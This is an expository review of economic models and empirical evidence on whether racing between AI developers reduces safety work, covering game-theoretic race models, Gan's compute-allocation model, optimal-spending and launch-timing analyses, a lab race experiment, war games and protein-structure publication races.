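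Risk compensation requires that developers are building less capable systems than they could. If they are already building the most capable systems they can, a safety breakthrough can't make them go faster, so it only lowers risk. A commenter on the forum post *notes on risk compensation* thinks this describes the present, with the world going approximately as fast as it can. If that is right, safety research lowers risk for now, and developers would start to trade some of its benefit for performance only once they had begun to restrain themselves.

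Developers can also use cheaper compute for either performance or safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and split it between the two. More capable systems may be harder to make safe, and a parameter θ measures how much harder. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer does more safety work.

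A developer might have 4 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, or an 80 percent chance, with performance and safety each growing with the square root of the compute spent on them. If cheaper chips let it quadruple both compute budgets, its performance doubles. Its chance of avoiding disaster then rises to 85 percent if θ is 0.5 and stays at 80 percent if θ is 1. If θ is 1.5, the chance falls to 74 percent, so the compute used for safety can become less adequate even when it quadruples and its share of the total stays the same.

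The same paper finds that a modest subsidy to just one developer can make things worse, because rivals cut back on safety to keep up. This can happen even if the money goes to the developer that fears disaster most. A very large subsidy works much better, because once the others can't compete, the favoured developer no longer has to spend on speed and can make its system as safe as it likes. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameters, but did not prove them in general. The last result also assumes that the prize is the only reason to want performance. A developer that values more capable AI for its own sake might keep going fast even without competition.

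### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two rival firms adjust their speed continuously as they watch each other, which none of the models above does. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the danger grows or stays the same as the gap widens. If g is 0.5 and both firms start at the threshold and develop at full speed for two years, they end up above it by the amount a firm can advance in one year at full speed.

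Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. Instead of racing, the firms can pace, which means that both move along the threshold at speed g. Whether they pace depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would hurt the firms as much as the changing risk in an endless race.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the threshold is not. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they race instead of pace.
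- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. This cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival races on.
- Between the two cutoffs, either can happen.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down on its own. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, the leader races because racing from the start earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, while pacing until its rival catches up and then resuming racing earns 0.3396.

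"Low" risk in this model can be very high by ordinary standards. If racing adds 20 percentage points a year to both firms' profit growth, permanent pacing can't hold unless the effective hazard is at least about an 18 percent chance of disaster a year. Firms accept such odds because they count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society. Even a firm with no rival would run ahead of safety if the hazard were smaller than the extra growth, (1 − g)α, so some of the danger doesn't come from rivalry.

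Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because it lowers both cutoffs. But the rate of safety progress, g, is fixed, so firms can't raise it by spending more. The model is about running out of time and doesn't cover how developers divide their budgets.

Starting to pace early also helps. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, a pause means a long wait without growth while safety catches up, and the existing systems stay dangerous until then. The leader may then prefer to keep racing, even if it would have paced under the same conditions had it started at the threshold.

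In the middle range, the threat that any departure starts a permanent race can keep both firms at the safe pace. This requires each firm to notice when the other speeds up. If firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them, a firm that cheats gains a lead before its rival reacts. With a six-month delay and g at 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. In part of the middle range, pacing therefore holds only if the delay is short enough. Pacing holds at any delay when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, and at no delay when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could work inside firms and report on their unreleased models.

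Openness thus reduces the danger in this model, whereas it increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Their teams choose only once, so they can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use that information to reward a rival's restraint.

Detecting a rival's moves isn't enough if the firms don't trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop development for good, where only further development adds risk. When the danger is high compared with the profit from continuing, each wants to stop only if the other does. If both are rational and see each other's moves immediately, they stop by a definite point. If each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster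 detection can do harm, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

### More firms sharing the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its budget into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This is the most direct theoretical case for a race causing a shortage of safety work, because safety gets less money even though the industry's total is unchanged.

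The model also implies that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that they do this because "other firms are racing."

An invented example shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Suppose that winning without a catastrophe is worth 10 to the winning firm, and that a catastrophe means a loss of 20 for every firm, whoever causes it. If a firm stays out, its rivals have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so its expected loss is 8. If it joins, the risk rises to 42 percent, but it gets a one-in-five chance of winning. Its expected loss is then about 7.2, so it joins. Even the winner has an expected loss of 2.6, but a firm's expected loss is 8.4 if a rival wins.

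Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms that would gain from a good outcome use some of the resources to protect it. Above that number, the effect on safety reverses. The same grant of compute could therefore ease the shortage of safety in an industry of two or three developers and worsen it in a crowded one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly may lead its rivals to slow down, contrary to the usual fear that restraint only helps rivals win.

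### How competition could favour safety

A large lead can remove the pressure to cut corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capabilities are known, a team whose lead is at least e chooses complete safety. The very large subsidy in Jensen and colleagues' model works for the same reason. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when two states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a wide gap is safer only if hostility is low, and it raises the risk between bitter enemies, according to the summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

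A leader also has to know it is far ahead, and its lead has to last as long as the safety work takes. In these models, any win without a disaster counts as a success, even if the winner then sets up a permanent dictatorship.

Customers may reward safety. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be negative, meaning that better performance makes safety easier. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. In Han and colleagues' long race, a developer caught cutting corners can't sell its product that round, which creates a similar incentive. This incentive applies to failures that customers can see before a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies under pressure to win the market invest in making products reliable but neglect research on catastrophic risks that are unlikely in the short term.

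Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that private liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause, raises the cost of deploying an unsafe system. But nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. Liability could still reduce existential risk if courts punished developers for smaller accidents with the same causes, or if regulators required insurance in advance.

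Finally, the prospect of disaster may itself deter rivals from racing ahead. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms hold back without any government involvement once the danger is high enough. Tan's result for states is more pessimistic. If a disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, it does not affect the choice between deploying first and letting the rival do so. The two results differ on whether holding back makes anyone safer. A leader that slows down at the frontier lowers the risk for everyone, at least until a rival passes it, but if the rival will deploy the same dangerous system anyway, holding back gives up the prize without reducing the risk.

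### What nobody has tested about the prize

Most of these models assume that coming first brings a much larger reward than coming second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the competitor with the highest score wins the whole race, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in arriving first. In Gan's calibrated model, removing the contest for the prize before the other factors closes most of the gap between how fast developers go when racing and how fast they would go if they chose together.

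It is unknown how much the winner of the race would gain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Developers might copy one another quickly, as they have so far, and share the market. But a short lead would be worth more during an intelligence explosion, so today's market may be a poor guide to what the winner would gain.

Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for AI developers either, or how many months a developer gains by dropping a given precaution. The time gained matters even if the prize is huge, because a developer has little reason to drop a safety test to gain only a day, unless a day is enough to decide the race.

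Developers can race even without a winner-take-all prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms earn profits continuously and the second firm keeps earning, yet both race when the hazard is low. Beliefs about the prize may also matter more than its actual size, because developers choose their speed before anyone knows what winning is worth.

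## Models of how much delay and safety spending would be enough

Calling safety work insufficient implies that some larger amount would have been enough. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate that amount, usually by asking when the reduction in danger would no longer justify another month of delay or another dollar for safety. Their answers range from launching superintelligence immediately to stretching an 18-month takeoff period to almost six years.

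### Compute, knowledge and danger in Gan's model

In the most detailed of these models, Gan compares three racing developers with the same three under a common rule. Each developer starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the developers do.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It grows at the speed

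φ(F) × √(xK)

where x is the share of compute in capability research and φ(F) is how productive AI of capability F is as a researcher. AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as AI at the start with the same compute. Because of the square root, a developer that cuts its research share loses less time than one might expect. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 22.

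Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month when the safety share is 5 percent, and faster when it is higher. The danger at any moment, which Gan calls the hazard, is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a system of that capability in use. The term with k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. The step hazard depends on how much capability developers add, however long they take. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards, and a year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts every later hazard by about 64 percent.

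The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard summed over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

So slowing down lets developers learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them for longer to the systems they already have. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in H from one more month of delay. At racing speed, the extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026, so the value of a month is roughly 0.083. A one-month delay would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

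### When developers accept another month

Under a common rule, all developers slow down together, so nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. The only cost is that profits arrive a month later. If developers discount future profits at a monthly rate r, they should accept another month of delay as long as its value, V, is at least r. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year.

A developer that slows down alone faces a different calculation. With N equal developers:

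- The industry's hazard falls by only V/N, because the other developers' systems are as dangerous as before.
- The developer loses r because its profits arrive later.
- It also loses κ(N−1)π/N because its chance of winning the prize falls. Here π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, and κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ.

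The developer accepts the month only if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three developers, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality 0.5, and the contest for the prize 7.5.

In the baseline, a month is worth less the slower development already is. Racing developers stop slowing down when it is still worth 8.3 percent, while developers under a common rule continue until it is worth only 0.25 percent. The results are:

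| | Compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, research still progresses with only 0.06 percent of compute because total compute keeps doubling. After 69 months there is about 2,900 times as much compute, so 0.06 percent of it is more than three times what racing developers put into research at the start. If a rule also slowed the building of data centres, the research would take much longer to finish at the same share.

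The common rule maximizes the developers' joint profits and leaves out everyone else's losses, so it isn't a social optimum either. The 6 percent is the risk that companies would accept for their own benefit if they could coordinate. Under a rule that also counted other people's lives, another month of delay would probably be worthwhile for a smaller reduction in hazard.

### More safety work at the same speed

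A simpler remedy is to make every developer spend more on safety without limiting its speed. Gan raises the safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, which makes safety learning about 1.6 times as fast. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent, partly because racing developers respond by putting the other 75 percent of their compute into capability research, leaving none for customers. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the model's equations would give a risk of about 46 percent. With a 25 percent safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1 percent.

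The same thing happens when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of research yields a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept to their old speed, but they speed up, and it falls only to 66 percent. This is the risk compensation that Trager and colleagues described. In the model, audits that let each developer choose its own speed, like those in the White House Accord of September 2026, lower risk only to the extent that they improve safety work.

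Restraint by a single developer doesn't help much. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Publishing all capability findings immediately would work as well as a common rule, because no developer could get ahead. But in practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

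In a companion paper, Gan asks whether compute for safety should come from customer services or capability research when a regulator controls a single developer. The regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. If the developer uses that compute for safety, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Using it early is better because knowledge gained at the start protects everything that follows. The best tested rule that also slowed capability research lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. Taking compute from research as well makes more sense if the regulator allows larger losses, since each further cut in services hurts customers more.

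Compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research, and which source loses less value also depends on how the compute is divided after the takeoff period. If customers will then get more than about 64 percent of it, they benefit from finishing early, and taking compute from them loses less value than taking it from research. The threshold changes with the developer's current budget. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and on those figures taking compute from capability research loses less value.

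### What Gan's numbers depend on

The 75 percent, like the 18 months, comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, as does the effect of safety research. Gan set that effect so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would cut the risk to 40 percent. The danger of a race is therefore an input to the model, which calculates only how much safer a slower race would be if these judgments are right. If the race carries a 25 percent risk instead, a month is worth 1.7 percent at racing speed, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent.

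Gan also assumed the racing speed, setting the research share at 50 percent and then choosing the value of κ that would make developers pick that share. No value of κ does this when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent.

Competition for the prize causes only part of the extra danger, and its share depends on whether the contest is removed before or after developers start counting all the hazard from their own research. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If developers first count all the hazard, the risk falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the race carries a 25 percent risk. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted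 hazard multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed, including the gain from winning, three times the weight it would otherwise have.

Delay can raise the risk in this model. If safety research produced no knowledge, each extra month would only add exposure. The same is true if all the danger comes from systems in use and is equally high at every level of capability, because there is then no greater danger ahead to prepare for.

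The effect of a pause also depends on when it begins. A month's pause cuts the hazard still to come by about 8 percent, but it adds a month of state hazard from the current system. With Gan's baseline numbers, a pause followed by a return to full speed lowers the risk if it begins in roughly the first 16 months of the takeoff period. A later pause raises the risk, because it keeps a very capable system in use for longer and the remaining development would have taken only about two months. A developer that could take the system out of use during the pause would avoid most of this problem.

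### Jones on how much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers money instead of speed. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and that it might cause human extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. People can spend a share s of their income during that period to make extinction less likely. At the best level of spending,

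s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is what people's remaining lives are worth to them, measured in years of consumption. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times the average American's annual consumption. If the risk is 1 percent and the effectiveness is only 0.01, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8 percent of GDP.

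The full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline, half of the 1 percent risk can't be removed at any price, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Changing one input at a time gives:

| | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
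| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also count one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and nearly always zero in the rest. Spending nothing is best when the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. A fivefold drop in the effectiveness of spending lowers the best level from 15.8 percent to zero, so the case for a large budget depends heavily on an input that Jones had to assume.

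The rows for 5 and 20 years show how far money can replace time. With half as long to prepare, people should spend slightly more each year, but the remaining risk is still 0.78 percent instead of 0.67 percent. Losing that time could increase the risk by more than this, because Jones's model doesn't include work that must be done in sequence.

These are large sums for a risk far below Gan's 75 percent, and Jones gets them without counting anyone who isn't alive yet. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach stricter conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They assume that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, and find that society should still refuse it if the one-off risk of extinction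 is above 0.28 percent. They also find that if nobody can stop AI, society should give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to remove even the very low risk that the most optimistic experts expect.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

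Waiting can be better than either launching now or never launching, because safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and g is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, people should wait until it is about 3 percent. If it falls by 10 percent a year, they should launch at about 19 percent, and if it falls by 1 percent a year, at about 69 percent. Slow safety work makes a more dangerous launch acceptable, because people keep dying while they wait and get little for it.

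*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The basic model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year from the start, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Because most deaths come late in life, about a third as many people would die during a delay of a year or two as the formula assumes.

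Bostrom then considers the case where safety work goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system, and sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year until it arrives, the best pause after arrival is 1.3 years. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is less than four months.

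This looks like the late pause that adds danger in Gan's model, but Bostrom's pause comes before deployment, when the new system isn't yet endangering anyone, whereas Gan's system is already in use. A late pause therefore works only as well as the developer can contain the system and resist using it. Bostrom also says a pause could backfire, for example if development moves to the military or to less careful countries, or if chips keep improving so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A leading developer that pauses alone avoids many of these problems, but its current lead would give it only a few months.

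### Delay and other existential risks

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers only which arrival date for superintelligence gives humanity the best chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, leaving out ordinary deaths. It guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point.

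Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to dangers that an aligned superintelligence could prevent. Based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together pose an existential risk of only about 0.003 percent a year. If these were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies pose a much larger combined risk, about 8 percent this century. The best argument for hurrying is that superintelligence might protect people from these dangers if it arrived first.

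Spread evenly over a century, though, 8 percent is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far below the one point that a year of alignment research is assumed to remove. Hurrying would be safer only if those technologies were about to become much more dangerous, or if alignment research achieved less than a tenth of what the analysis assumes. During a long delay, chips could also become cheap enough for many small groups, some without safety teams, to build superintelligence.

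### Why the answers differ

The choice of whose lives count can reverse the answer even when everything else is the same. The 2022 analysis starts with a risk of 50 percent that falls by one point a year. With those numbers, waiting is clearly better if the aim is to avoid existential catastrophe, but launching at once is better in Bostrom's basic model. In that model, 2.5 percent of people die during a year's delay, and half of them would have survived a launch and gone on to live for centuries. That loss of 1.25 percent outweighs the one-point gain in safety. With the real death rate of about 0.8 percent, the loss is only 0.4 percent, and a year's delay is worthwhile even by Bostrom's standard.

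Bostrom leaves future generations out of his calculation and notes that a full judgment would have to include more. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström still calls the paper's support for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. If such people run the leading companies, they may consider safety work finished well before future generations would.

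The results also depend on what people expect to gain from AI. For Growiec and Prettner the benefit is faster growth, and extra consumption is worth less to people the richer they are. For Bostrom the benefit is centuries of additional life. Jones found in earlier work that much larger risks become acceptable if AI lowers death rates. The tolerable risk of 0.28 percent and the cut-off of 97 percent therefore rest on different assumptions about what AI would do for people.

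Discounting can favour either speed or delay, depending on the model. In Gan's model, it is the only reason for developers under a common rule to hurry, because delay postpones their profits. In Bostrom's model, it usually favours waiting, because a launch carries an immediate risk of death while most of the gain from a successful one lies centuries away. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay in Bostrom's model increases from zero to 29 years when the discount rate rises from zero to 3 percent. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero again.

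Much of the difference between Bostrom's and Gan's results comes from how productive they assume safety work to be. Both treat a year of delay as a similar loss, about 2.5 percent in Bostrom's basic model and 3 percent in Gan's common rule. But Gan assumes that safety research removes 64 percent of the remaining hazard each year, while Bostrom assumes 10 percent or less in many cases. With Gan's rate and a starting risk of 75 percent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 40 months and a risk of about 2 percent at launch. The comparison is rough because the danger builds up during development in Gan's model and comes all at once in Bostrom's. Still, someone who accepts Gan's view of safety research should favour a delay of years even on Bostrom's assumptions about whose lives count.

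None of these rates was measured. Gan fitted the effect of safety research to another group's judgment, Jones and the 2022 analysis assumed their rates, and Bostrom tried rates ranging from no progress to 99 percent a year.

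## Evidence from laboratory games, war games and races between scientists

The models of racing assume that people give up safety for speed whenever they benefit from doing so. Few researchers have tested this directly. Some have paid volunteers to race one another or put officials through simulated crises, while others have studied scientists and regulators who hurry in their ordinary work.

### An online race for £2

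*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* turned the formal race game into an online experiment. Each participant ran a company that competed with one other participant's company. In every round both chose SAFE, which moved them forward one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. The players also earned a few points in each round:

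| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays SAFE | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2 |

Winners, including those who tied, could then have a setback that wiped out all their points from the race. The chance of a setback rose with how often they had played UNSAFE, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished.

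Under these rules, a player can gain a lot by taking a little risk. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play SAFE can each expect 59 points. If one of them plays UNSAFE once, that player wins outright. Even in the 90 percent group, the chance of a setback is then only 10 percent, so the player can expect about 99 points. If both always play UNSAFE, each can expect 61 points in the 10 percent group, slightly more than if both had always played SAFE, but only 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group.

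After the first round, participants played UNSAFE 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the other two. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that the 90 percent group would play more safely than the 60 percent group, and that people's willingness to take risks in ordinary gambles would be related to how often they played UNSAFE. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its members played UNSAFE more often by about a third of a standard deviation, but 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference is not statistically significant in a regression that adjusts for nationality and for paired players' influence on each other.

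The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. Among players who had just played SAFE, the odds of choosing UNSAFE next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played UNSAFE. When both players had just played SAFE, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of UNSAFE by about a third. That second result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just played UNSAFE, the estimated effect of being behind is slightly negative. In the type of analysis that the researchers had planned, which gives each pair its own baseline, a rival's UNSAFE choice multiplies the odds by 1.3 instead of 1.8, and neither this effect nor the effect of being behind is significant. It is plausible that being behind leads players to choose UNSAFE, since people in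 other contest experiments have often taken more risks when they were unlikely to win, but this experiment adds only weak support.

The researchers also simulated a population with four strategies: always playing SAFE, always playing UNSAFE, opening with SAFE and then copying the rival's last move, and opening with UNSAFE and then copying. With a lot of random behaviour added, the simulation roughly reproduced how often people in each group had played UNSAFE. With less randomness, always playing UNSAFE did best in the 10 percent group, opening with UNSAFE and then copying did best in the 60 percent group, and opening with SAFE and then copying did best in the 90 percent group. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so copying alone could produce these overall frequencies without any fear of falling behind.

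A more basic limit is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. The experiment shows how people behave in a race, but without a group that played alone, it can't show that racing made them act less safely. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality.

### War games

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which players run the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. Its facilitators ran 43 games over about four years and concluded that races were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players negotiated international agreements in many games, but it was repeatedly unclear whether the agreements would hold.

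TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the US team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, rather than the players, decided that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

The think tank RAND runs shorter exercises, in which players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. By October 2025 it had held 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of its researchers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario closest to an AI race. Players first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company says it has already built AGI and asks the government for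 help.

Players disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about the danger. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the US advantage for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This fits the models in which the prize and the fear of a rival's success drive the race. It also means the recommendations could depend largely on the choice of players.

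RAND's newer published exercises concern other dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions about AI-designed viruses, with 119 participants who were senior officials, analysts or subject experts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in three countries, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. These players are much closer to real decision-makers than internet volunteers are, but the exercises weren't designed to test whether competition reduces safety.

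None of these games is strong evidence about what governments would do. The organizers invite the players and write the scenario. In RAND's scenario a rival Chinese programme exists from the start, and no run left it out for comparison. Repeating a game with the same rules and facilitators may also repeat its assumptions. Players lose nothing themselves if their country loses, and a two-hour session leaves no room for the months of staff work and lobbying that shape a real decision. Girven describes the aim of RAND's games as "not prediction but preparedness", and they seem better suited to that. For example, players in the race scenario realized that the government would need a quick way to check a company's claim to have built AGI.

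### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. These scores give economists a rare objective measure of how carefully people worked while racing.

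Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition lowers quality. They couldn't observe how much competition a scientist expected, so they compared important proteins, which should attract more teams, with less important ones. To measure importance, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. As expected, structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile, though only about one in ten structures at the 90th percentile was in a race.

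Among about 16,000 protein structures from universities and companies, teams finished the important ones about two and a half months faster, on projects that otherwise took about 1.8 years. The important structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile. The same lead scientists did worse work on their more important projects, so a preference for important proteins among careless scientists doesn't explain the result.

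The quality gap might also arise because important proteins are harder to study. Larger proteins are harder to work on, but adjusting for size reduced the gap by only about 10 percent. Hill and Stein then looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with covering as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race. They did about as well as other scientists on unimportant proteins and better on important ones, and they spent slightly longer on those. If important proteins are harder for everyone, the difference between the two kinds of team should be due to competition. By that measure, competition makes scientists finish important structures more than four months faster and lowers the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

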